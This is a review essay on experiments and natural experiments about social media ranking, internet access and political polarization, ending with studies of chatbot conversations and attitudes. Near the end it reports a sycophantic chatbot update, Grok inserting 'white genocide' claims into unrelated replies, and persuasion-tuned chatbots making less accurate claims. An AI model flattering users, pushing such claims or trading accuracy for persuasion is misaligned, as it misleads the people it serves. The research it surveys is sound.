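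Engagement-based ranking seems to select divisive posts. Twitter users felt better about their own political group and worse about the other after reading tweets picked by the platform's engagement-based algorithm than after reading tweets from a chronological feed, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. But these were reactions to single tweets, and researchers have to change a ranking for days or months to find out whether it has a lasting effect on attitudes.

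Researchers can change a feed with the company's help, by having its engineers alter the ranking for randomly chosen users. They can also pay people to use a setting the platform already offers, or ask them to install a browser extension. The extension intercepts posts before they appear on the screen and sends them to the researchers' server, where a language model scores each one. The server then returns the posts in a new order. This takes time, and a slow feed might annoy people or drive them away, so the researchers delay the comparison group's feed by the same amount.

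### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta staff and outside academics ran several feed experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. One, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested the theory that social media polarizes people by surrounding them with others who agree with them. It used a Facebook model that scores each user's politics from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and it scored pages and groups by their audiences. For a conservative user, any friend, page or group scoring 0.6 or more was like-minded, and any scoring 0.4 or less was on the other side.

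For three months, Facebook ranked all posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen half of 23,377 users. These posts made up 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the comparison group. The share of posts from the other side was only slightly higher in the treated group, at 27.9% compared with 20.7%, because posts from politically mixed sources filled much of the space. Treated users also reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw.

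None of the eight preregistered attitude measures changed significantly, including affective polarization and ideological extremity. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 SD on any of them. The test of affective polarization was much more sensitive and could reliably detect an effect as small as 0.019 SD, roughly one year of affective polarization's long-run growth in the United States.

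One explanation Nyhan and colleagues give is that politics is a small part of Facebook. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median American user saw. The treated group saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day (92 instead of 143), so at that rate the experiment removed only three or four political posts a day. The researchers add that people are hard to persuade in the middle of a heated campaign. They also warn that increasing like-minded content might do harm even if reducing it doesn't help, but for ethical reasons they didn't test an increase.

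Another experiment gave people a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. It covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to an announcement from the lead author's university (Princeton SPIA, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023). Guess, Malhotra and colleagues found no significant change in issue polarization, affective polarization or political knowledge over three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023).

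That result is hard to interpret because the chronological feed changed many things at once, and their effects could have cancelled out. People saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, which might push them apart. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more from moderate friends, and these changes might bring them together. They also spent much less time on the platforms and more on TikTok, YouTube and other sites, as Fortune (2023) reported.

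The team also removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of about 23,000 Facebook users. *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these people saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. Their polarization didn't change, but their knowledge of the news fell, apparently because more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. The drop in knowledge shows that the change was large enough to affect people and that the surveys could detect an effect. In the deactivation experiments, too, knowledge changed within weeks while feelings about parties barely moved.

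### The dispute over the comparison feed

The result of an experiment on a live product depends on what the comparison group receives, which the company can change at any time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the 2020 election, many of them intended to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes affected the ordinary feed, which was the comparison condition in the chronological experiment, but the published paper on that experiment did not report them.

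Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ordinary feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of this difference. Using a separate Meta dataset covering more than a thousand news outlets, they found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after the election, while the measures were in force. Readers could therefore be wrong to take the difference as evidence that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

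In a rough calculation, if the chronological feed contained 100 units of untrustworthy content, the ordinary feed contained 59. Undoing a 24% drop gives 59 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 78, so without the measures the ordinary feed would have contained about 22% less than the chronological one instead of 41% less. This probably overcorrects, because the drop began on November 3 and covered only a little over half of the experiment. However, a surge in election falsehoods could have hidden part of the measures' effect, and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. The ordinary feed probably did show people less untrustworthy content, but by a smaller margin than the published figure.

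Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have changed their results. Bagchi and colleagues reply that this caveat doesn't cover a comparison feed that changes halfway through the experiment. Their objection is right about the original paper's main claim on misinformation. The finding on attitudes still holds in a narrower form, because Facebook assigned people to the feeds at random. Those with the chronological feed ended up no more or less polarized than those with the feed Meta was running that autumn, but the experiment can't show how the chronological feed would compare with Facebook's ranking in an ordinary year.

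The like-minded and reshare experiments ran over the same months. The emergency measures applied to both groups in each experiment, so comparing the groups is still fair. But if Meta had already removed some of the most inflammatory posts from everyone's feed, there was less left for the experiments to remove.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All of the 2020 experiments took something away from people who had been using Facebook or Instagram, often for years. Like deactivation studies, they could miss an effect that persists after its cause is gone. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested for this by turning the algorithm on for some users and off for others.

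In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. Researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds for seven weeks that summer and paid them a few dollars to stick with it. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed before the study, and the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who had used the algorithmic one.

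Switching users from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed, they gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and more of them rejected the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. More also had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (41% compared with 33%).

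Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on these opinions. The estimate was a shift of 0.017 SD to the right. The interval implied by its p-value, roughly −0.03 to +0.06, excludes a 0.12 SD move back to the left. If the researchers had run only the second experiment, they would have concluded that X's algorithm did not influence political opinion.

#### What users keep

The researchers traced the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts from news organizations made up 27% of the chronological feed but 11% of the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (27% versus 22%) and of conservative posts (17% versus 15%).

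People who switched the algorithm on began to follow some of the accounts it showed them, especially conservative activists. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off doesn't undo this, because a chronological feed shows posts from every account a user follows. People in the experiment who had used the algorithm for years kept following the accounts it had led them to.

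This explanation fits the data, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the asymmetry itself. Fewer than half of the participants let the researchers see which accounts they followed, and the researchers didn't assign people to follow particular accounts. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news than those who kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control. Some chronological users had probably used the algorithm before, because the platform had introduced it in 2016, so its effect on a complete newcomer could be larger.

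#### A shift to the right can still widen the gap

Affective polarization and party loyalty did not change. X's algorithm seems to have moved Republicans and independents to the right, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed. When only one side moves away from the other, the gap on issues grows, so the result hints at more issue polarization with no change in how the parties feel about each other. However, the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably, and the researchers grouped independents with Republicans.

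The direction of the shift may also be specific to X in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the algorithm promotes whatever attracts engagement, which in this case was conservative content. In another country, the same ranking method could favour the left.

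### Changing the posts themselves

Switching between algorithmic and chronological feeds changes many kinds of content at once. With language models, researchers can now identify one kind of post and move only those posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, and reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), later published in *Science*.

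Their model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to compromise. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. Such posts initially made up about 11% of participants' feeds. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of the treated group, who saw 91% fewer of them than the comparison group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the reader's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

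People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on the 100-point thermometer (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder (interval 0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so neither result would be convincing alone, but they are more persuasive together because two separate experiments produced opposite effects, as predicted. Also, 74% of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, so they are unlikely to have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

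The two changes had effects of similar size, even though one removed most hostile posts and the other added only a few a day. Adding hostile content may have a larger effect than removing it, as Nyhan and colleagues suspected, but the intervals are wide and the added posts were a different mix from those removed.

Piccardi and colleagues measured only people's feelings towards the other party, not the gap between their feelings towards the two parties. They took their final measurement the day after the experiment ended, so they don't know how long the change lasted. Changing the feed also affected people's anger and sadness while they were scrolling, but that effect had gone by the final survey.

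#### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar extension to test whether gentler rankings work over months and on more than one platform. From September 2024 to February 2025 they altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 people, who either kept the ordinary ranking or received one of five alternatives:

- posts and comments showing curiosity, compassion or reasoning moved up
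- the same, with insults and moral outrage moved down
- political posts replaced with ones that defy stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- political posts replaced with ones that a language model expected both parties to value
- news added from 95 credible sources with a range of political leanings

Pooled across all five, the new rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The index combines thermometer ratings with how comfortable people are having friends from each party. The thermometer gap alone shrank by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues estimate that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over the long run, so the drop reverses about two and a half years of growth. People became warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own.

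All five estimates pointed towards less polarization, but only two were statistically significant on their own: those for moving insults down and constructive posts up together (0.042 SD) and for adding news (0.044 SD). Support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, empathy with the other party and well-being didn't change. Knowledge of the news didn't change either, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. They spent about 20 seconds less per day on Facebook and 20 seconds more on X.

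The pooled result is fragile. It was statistically significant at the 5% level, but it was for one of ten primary outcomes, and the preregistration did not give the exact formula for the index. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, far fewer than the planned maximum of about 12,000. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between the groups. Requiring people to keep the extension for a week did not bias the comparison, because nobody's feed changed during the first two weeks.

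The effect of a full rollout could also be larger. The extension worked only on computers, and the study accepted people who did as little as 30% of their social media use there, so a participant could have seen the ordinary ranking on their phone for up to 70% of their use. The experiment also didn't change what people posted, but if a platform adopted one of these rankings, politicians and journalists might write differently.

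### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Time to last survey | Feelings about parties | Other attitudes and knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook, 2020 | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | 3 months | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm off | 3 months | No significant effect | No significant effect |
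| Facebook, 2020 | No reshares | 3 months | No significant effect | News knowledge fell |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | No measurable effect | 0.12 SD to the right |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
| X, 2024 | Hostile posts down or up | 7 days of changes | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder | Not a main outcome |
| Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | Five gentler rankings | 3 to 4 months | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller | No change in empathy, support for violence or news knowledge |

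Some of these results conflict less than they seem to. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on a measure combining party loyalty and affective polarization, but their p-values imply margins of error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04 SD, so the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the 0.027 SD in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The like-minded experiment on Facebook was sensitive enough to detect an effect of that size on affective polarization, so its null result needs another explanation.

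The most plausible explanation is that the experiments changed different types of content. Nyhan and colleagues changed whose posts people saw on Facebook, but this hardly altered the tone, since uvcivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine tenths of the hostile posts, whoever wrote them. If hostility towards the other party is what makes people dislike it, the Facebook experiment barely reduced the cause.

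Platforms also differ in how much political content their users see. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X were political, compared with about 7% for the median Facebook user. The two teams classified posts differently, but not differently enough to explain the gap. Changing the order of posts therefore changes a person's political reading far more on X than on Facebook.

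The X experiment showed that the direction of the switch matters for opinions on policy and current events. Direction can't fully explain changes in feelings about parties, because Piccardi and colleagues changed those feelings by taking content away from existing users. At least part of people's dislike of the other party therefore depends on what they have read recently.

The size of the effect depended surprisingly little on how long the experiment lasted. A week of fewer hostile posts had at least as large an effect as several months of gentler rankings, although the two studies used different measures. Feelings may react quickly to a change in the feed and then stay at the new level for as long as the change lasts. Alternatively, the effect may fade as people get used to the new feed, and the longer study may have measured only what remained.

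The experiments also differed in the outcomes they measured. The opinions that changed on X were about a war and criminal investigations in the news at the time, whereas the 2020 experiments mostly measured long-held views.

These experiments differ in several of these respects at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes. It is better to test several changes on the same platforms at the same time, as Stray and colleagues did. But even with 9,386 people, they couldn't statistically distinguish the ranking that moved insults down from the one that only moved constructive posts up.

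### Rules for testing any product

Researchers should switch a feature on for some people and off for others, because the two effects can differ. They should also try to randomize who starts without it. On X, people had chosen their original feed, so personality could account for part of the asymmetry. A company launching a new feature, such as chatbot memory, could delay it for a random group of users and later switch it off for some randomly chosen users who had received it, so that the groups would differ only by chance.

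Before the experiment begins, researchers should work out what users will keep when it ends. On X, they kept the list of accounts they followed. A chatbot user might keep saved memories, written instructions about how the chatbot should answer, or just the habit of asking it about the news. If these remain after the feature is turned off, users aren't back where they started. One solution is to clear the saved memories and instructions for a random half of the group.

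The comparison condition needs as much attention as the treatment, because companies update chatbots, as they do feeds, often without announcing it. Researchers should record the version each person uses and send the chatbot the same test questions every day to detect changes in its answers. If the chatbot changes during the experiment, they can estimate the effect separately before and after the change.

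A large percentage change in exposure can be tiny in practice, as the three or four political posts a day on Facebook illustrate, so it is worth running a short pilot to count how much of the suspected content reaches each group. If the groups hardly differ, the researchers should strengthen the treatment or recruit people who see more politics. They should also include phones as well as computers, or at least measure how much use the experiment misses.

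As in a deactivation study, the outcomes should include feelings about each party and opinions on events that are still unfolding. Researchers should report results for left and right separately, because an average can hide a widening gap between them. A sample of a few hundred people will usually be too small, because the feed experiments that changed feelings about parties did so by only a degree or two on the thermometer.

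## Comparing countries, periods and sudden changes in access

Deactivation and feed experiments change what a few thousand people see for a few weeks. To study a whole society over years, researchers compare countries, age groups or regions that had more of a technology with others that had less. These comparisons can detect slow changes, including changes among people who never use the technology. But nobody assigned the technology at random, so researchers have to rule out other explanations for the differences they find.

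### Trends in twelve countries

*Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2024) combined 149 surveys from twelve rich countries. It measured the gap between each person's rating of their own party and their average rating of the other parties, weighted by those parties' size. In the United States, this gap grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. These figures are higher than those from Iyengar and colleagues, probably in part because Boxell and colleagues left out people who named a party only when pressed.

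The table shows the average change in points per decade.

| Country | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | +5.6 | +2.8 | +9.3 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.4 |
| France | +2.6 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | +1.7 | +3.4 |
| Canada | +1.5 | −0.1 | +4.7 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −2.3 | +6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −4.7 | +0.5 |
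| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Norway | −1.5 | −3.0 | +0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | +3.4 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 |

Internet use rose in all twelve countries, but polarization fell in six of them over the whole period. Going online therefore doesn't always make a country more polarized. Meta's head of research, Raychoudhury (2022), made a similar point in the company's defence, writing in *What the Research on Social Media's Impact on Democracy and Daily Life* that polarization is decreasing in parts of the world where social media use is rising.

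The last two columns make that defence look weaker. Few people were online before the late 1990s, so the whole-period figures mostly mix years with and without the internet. In every country except Switzerland, the trend was more upward (or less downward) after 2000 than before. Germany is the only clear case of a continued fall, and its decline slowed from 4.6 points a decade to 2.4. Without the internet, German polarization might have kept falling at the old rate. We can infer a technology's effect from a country's trend only if we know what the trend would have been without it.

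The later figures don't show that the internet increased polarization either. Most are based on three to seven surveys, and only the American and German trends after 2000 are statistically distinguishable from zero. Those years also included a financial crisis and the emergence of several new parties. Social media became widely used only some years after 2000, but there are too few surveys to look for a second break in the trends around 2012.

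A better test is whether polarization grew faster where internet use grew faster. Boxell and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two. Growth in polarization was most clearly associated with polarization among politicians, though politicians may be responding to hostile voters or to social media. With only twelve countries, all of which went online at around the same time, the test would probably miss a moderate effect.

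The same technology may also have different effects in different countries. *Social media users experience more political hostility...* (Bor, Marie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries. People experienced more hostility online in countries with more inequality and less democracy, and those who were hostile online were also hostile offline. Little political hostility in Norway over a decade is therefore weak evidence about Facebook's effects in the United States.

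### Old people, young people and the internet

Comparing groups within one country removes many national differences. In 2017, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro combined eight measures of US polarization into an index, which had risen by 28% in 20 years. In a Cato Institute (2017) research brief, they report that the index rose twice as much among people aged 65 and over as among those aged 18–39, although the older group used social media at about a third of the younger group's rate. If the internet were the main cause, the index should have risen most among young adults.

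If social media alone explained both increases, its effect per user would have to be six times as large among the old (2 ÷ 1/3 = 6). That's hard to believe, but social media could be a smaller cause alongside others, such as partisan television. Polarization Research Lab's *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, a review of the study, reports that rising internet use accounts for at most 17% of the increase in the index.

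This upper limit depends on the assumption that internet use has the same effect in every group and affects only the people who use it. The three economists acknowledge that internet use may affect older people more, and that polarized young people may influence their elders directly or by pushing politicians and the media towards extremes. They think these effects would have to be implausibly large to make the internet the main cause. The review also criticizes the index for averaging measures of different things. Voting for one party across the whole ballot and holding consistently liberal or conservative views both increased more among likely internet users, the opposite of the overall pattern.

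Comparing users with non-users over time raises another problem, because the mix of people using a technology changes. Early internet users were unusual, and later almost everyone was online. In *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome*, the same economists deal with this by predicting each person's internet use from characteristics such as age and education, using the same formula every year. A study of chatbot users from 2023 to 2026 would need a similar correction. Otherwise, researchers might mistake the arrival of less politically engaged users for a calming effect of chatbots.

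### Difference-in-differences

Mobile internet gives researchers a better comparison because it reached some places years before others. Suppose, in an invented example, that the thermometer gap in one town rises from 40 to 46 after the town gets 3G, the first phone network fast enough for ordinary web use. Over the same years, the gap in a town without 3G rises from 38 to 41. The before-and-after change in the first town is 6 points, but the second town suggests that 3 of those points would have come anyway:

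effect of 3G = (46 − 40) − (41 − 38) = 3

This method is called difference-in-differences. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without 3G the towns' gaps would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. This assumption could easily fail, because phone companies build first where they expect the most customers, and such towns may already be polarizing faster. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before 3G arrived, but not whether they would have stayed parallel without it. They also have to assume that 3G in one town doesn't affect the other, and that the kind of people living in each town stays much the same.

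*Mobile Internet and Political Polarization* (Melnikov, 2023) applied the method to 1,765,114 Americans in 31,499 ZIP codes, using Gallup polls from 2008 to 2017. After 3G arrived, Democratic voters became more liberal and Republican voters more conservative. These shifts widened the gap between the two groups on issues, which is evidence against the idea that the internet had nothing to do with American polarization.

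However, Gallup's daily polls interviewed new people each time, so the change could partly reflect sorting. Some conservative Democrats may have left their party after 3G arrived. To separate sorting from persuasion, researchers need surveys that follow the same people over time.

The method can also go wrong when 3G reaches towns at different times, because simple versions compare towns that are just getting it with towns that already have it. Suppose 3G widens the gap in a town by 1 point every year after it arrives. In the year after a second town gets 3G, the gap widens by 1 point in both towns, so the estimated effect is zero. Newer versions avoid this by comparing each town only with places that 3G hasn't reached yet.

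### Instrumental variables

Researchers can also use an instrument, which is something that changes access to a technology but has no other connection with politics. In *The Hostile Audience*, Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar (2017) used state right-of-way laws, which affect how easily companies can lay cables along public roads.

The calculation has three steps. Suppose that 60% of homes have broadband in states with permissive laws and 50% in states with strict ones, so the laws change access by 10 percentage points. Next, compare partisan hostility in the two sets of states. Say it is 0.2 points higher in the permissive ones. Finally, divide:

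effect of broadband = difference in hostility ÷ difference in access = 0.2 ÷ 0.10 = 2 points

This is the same division that gives the complier average causal effect in an experiment, with the law in place of random assignment. It estimates the effect on households that have broadband only because their state made it easy to build.

The instrument must change access noticeably, without pushing some households towards broadband and others away from it. It must also be unrelated to other causes of hostility and affect hostility only through broadband. The division magnifies any error from violating these last two conditions. In the example, if permissive states were 0.1 points more hostile for a reason unrelated to broadband, the estimate would be wrong by a full point.

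Lelkes and colleagues found that broadband increased partisan hostility in both 2004 and 2008, regardless of people's interest in politics, and led partisans to consume more partisan media. The study relies on differences in right-of-way laws between states, but a state's politics may influence both its laws and its voters. A separate review from the Polarization Research Lab suggests comparing hostility before and after broadband arrived, but notes that there may not be enough survey data from earlier years. The broadband study also covers a period when most people had never used social media, so its result mainly concerns websites.

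Lightning is a less political instrument because legislatures don't control it. Frequent strikes damage phone equipment and slow the spread of mobile internet, and *Mobile Internet Access and Desire to Migrate* uses them to predict how fast coverage grew. The idea comes from *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, in which Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya studied 840,537 people in 116 countries. But storms can also cut electricity and television, which could affect politics independently of mobile internet.

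As 3G spread, confidence in government fell and populist parties gained votes, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2021). Neither change is polarization by itself, since both political sides may have lost confidence equally.

### Why these studies clash with experiments

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) is the largest survey of this literature. It covers 496 articles, and most of those on polarization linked digital media to more of it. Digital media was also associated with lower trust and more populism, but with more political participation and, less consistently, more knowledge. The harmful associations came mainly from established democracies, and many of the beneficial ones came from emerging democracies.

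Only 24 of the 496 articles reported causal evidence, and fewer still dealt with polarization. The rest mostly show that polarization and digital media use are correlated, which would also happen if polarized people spend more time online. Adding more surveys of this kind does little to solve that problem. The causal studies mostly found effects in the same direction as the correlations, with some exceptions. For example, showing people opposing views increased polarization on Twitter, but subscribing them to opposing news outlets on Facebook reduced it.

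Bak-Coleman and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the review, point out that studies using instruments find harm more consistently than randomized experiments. Much of this disagreement may be because the studies measure different things. A broadband study typically measures the effect of the whole internet arriving over several years, in a place where the neighbours get it too. A deactivation experiment measures the effect of removing one app for a few weeks from people who have long used it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare such short studies to a two-week trial of quitting smoking, which would find that quitting makes people irritable and heavier but would miss the health benefits.

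Selective publication could also explain part of the disagreement. In their review, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found surprisingly few null results. Researchers had preregistered only 13 of the 354 associations that the review examined most closely, so many had room to choose which analyses to report. Researchers on the large Facebook experiments of 2020 had much less room to choose. In *A Comment on "A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence"*, Xia, Ye and Debnath (2025) reproduced the review's main claims and added 110 newer papers. Their work makes errors in the review less likely, but it can't account for studies that nobody published.

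The instrument and 3G studies are therefore reasonable evidence that the internet as a whole increased polarization in some places. They are much weaker evidence about Facebook in particular, and they provide no direct evidence about chatbots.

### Sudden changes to chatbots

Researchers could use a chatbot's sudden disappearance or change as a natural experiment, as they did with new 3G phone masts. Several such events look promising at first.

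| Event | Who it affected | How long it lasted | What else was happening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy's block of ChatGPT, spring 2023 | People in Italy | About four weeks | A new opposition leader had just taken over |
| ChatGPT outages | Users in many countries at once | Usually hours | Different each time |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update, April 2025 | ChatGPT users worldwide | About four days | Canada's general election |
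| Grok's altered answers, May 2025 | People who saw Grok's replies on X | Hours | The US had just admitted white South Africans as refugees |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's top models, June 2026 | Users of those two models | 19 days | A public dispute over government control of AI |
| ChatGPT's expanded memory, spring 2025 | Paying users outside Europe first | Permanent, with a head start of weeks | Other ChatGPT updates |

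Italy is the only country to have lost a major chatbot while its neighbours kept it. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there after the data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians turned to tools that get around blocks.

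That study worked because the website GitHub records programmers' output hour by hour. There is no such record of political attitudes, and few Italians used ChatGPT at the time. Suppose 5% did, and that losing it changed their thermometer gap by 0.03 SD, about the size of the Facebook estimate from 2020. Italy's national average would then have moved by 0.0015 SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 14 million interviews in Italy and 14 million in a comparison country before the block, and the same numbers again during it. ChatGPT also had almost no information about events after 2021, so it could have given Italians little information about that spring's politics.

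Researchers could use chatbot outages to test the argument that chatbots take time away from social media. Web traffic and app data are available by the minute, so researchers could see whether people whose chatbot fails go to a search engine, a news site or their social media feed. Outages happen repeatedly and at fairly arbitrary times, so researchers could combine dozens of them. However, outages are too short to change how people feel about political parties, and no survey measures those feelings every hour.

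The GPT-4o update is the most appealing case to study because it made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic and OpenAI then reversed it. An effect that appeared with the update and faded after the reversal would be more convincing than one that followed a single change. But the update reached users everywhere within days, so the only comparison groups are people who used other chatbots or none. Daily polls, which could track such a brief change, are run mainly during election campaigns. Canada was in a campaign at the time, but its final days would have affected the same attitudes. OpenAI had a better comparison than any outsider because it had tried the update on some users before launch. Adding a few political questions to that trial could have made it an experiment on polarization.

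Grok's change was much narrower. Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Because the change was narrow, researchers could in principle compare shifts in beliefs about South Africa with shifts in beliefs about other countries. But many people learned of the replies from mocking news reports, and the refugees had put the same claims in the news two days earlier. Researchers couldn't use surveys to separate these influences unless they knew who had seen Grok's replies and when.

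Anthropic's two most advanced models were unavailable for longer, from June 12 to July 1, 2026, because the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw them (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Users could still turn to other chatbots, so a study of the event would compare a very good chatbot with a slightly worse one. A Claude subscriber who became angrier with the administration that month may also have been reacting to the order itself, which would violate the assumption that the event affects attitudes only through chatbot use.

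Staggered launches of memory are the best of these opportunities. They make little political news, their effects can build up, and users who don't yet have the feature provide a comparison. In April 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, first for paying users outside Europe. Paying users differ from free ones, and American politics differs from British politics, but researchers could subtract twice:

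effect of memory = (change among US subscribers − change among US free users) − (change among UK subscribers − change among UK free users)

Any change in the gap between subscribers and free users cancels out if it is the same in both countries, and so does any national event that affects both groups equally. The sycophantic update two weeks later would also cancel out, unless memory made it worse. The main weakness is that UK subscribers had to wait only weeks, and a feature that accumulates information about its users may need longer to affect their views. Researchers would also have needed surveys from before April 2025 that recorded people's country, subscription and feelings about each party.

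### When almost everyone has a chatbot

Phone companies built 3G networks gradually, so for years some towns had 3G and others didn't. ChatGPT came out in most of the world on the same day in November 2022, and people could use it over connections they already had. Its spread depended mainly on who wanted to use it, which is a much worse basis for comparison than where phone companies had built 3G.

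As adoption approaches 100%, even that comparison disappears. The remaining non-users become less like everyone else, and AI summaries in search engines reach many of them anyway. Comparing heavy users with light ones doesn't solve the problem, because people choose how much to use a chatbot. Researchers will increasingly have to study how changes in features, prices or rules affect people who already use chatbots, but such studies can't measure the total effect of chatbots on society.

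The surveys most worth starting now are panels, which interview the same people repeatedly and so need far fewer respondents. With new respondents each time, detecting an effect of 0.03 SD among users takes about 35,000 affected and 35,000 unaffected users in each period. If people's answers in the two periods correlate at 0.8, a panel needs only about 7,000 in each group.

A useful panel would ask the same political questions as a deactivation study and record which chatbots people use, whether they pay, whether memory is on and how often they ask about politics. Interviews should be spread across every week of the year, so that some fall just before any unexpected block or update. The panel should also include as many non-users as possible, particularly in countries where adoption is still low, and keep following them after they start using chatbots. A survey that begins after they have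 all adopted chatbots can ask about their earlier attitudes, but people's memories of these are unreliable.

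## Experiments with a single chatbot conversation

Researchers can test how a chatbot affects opinions without waiting for an outage or an update. They can recruit people online, ask their views on an issue, have them talk to a chatbot for a few minutes, and ask again. Most of the experimental evidence on chatbots and political attitudes comes from studies like this. In these studies, one conversation can make people's views more extreme or more moderate, depending mainly on what the researchers told the chatbot to do. The results are much weaker evidence about the chatbots people use at home, which have different instructions.

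### How the design works

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *Science*) is the largest of these studies. UK adults on Prolific rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Some then talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a position fixed in advance, while others had no persuasive conversation. Chats could last from two to ten exchanges and averaged seven, or about nine minutes. Both groups then rated the statement again, and the effect is the difference between their average final ratings.

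Researchers use the opening rating to see which side a person is on. Asking the same people twice also makes the estimate much more precise, as in a panel survey. But someone who answers a question about immigration, argues about immigration with a chatbot and then sees the same question again can probably guess what the study is about.

### How far one conversation moves people

Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 responses, using 19 language models and 707 issues. Chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points towards the chosen position. Chatbots told to provide lots of facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, but their claims were less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Giving the chatbot information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

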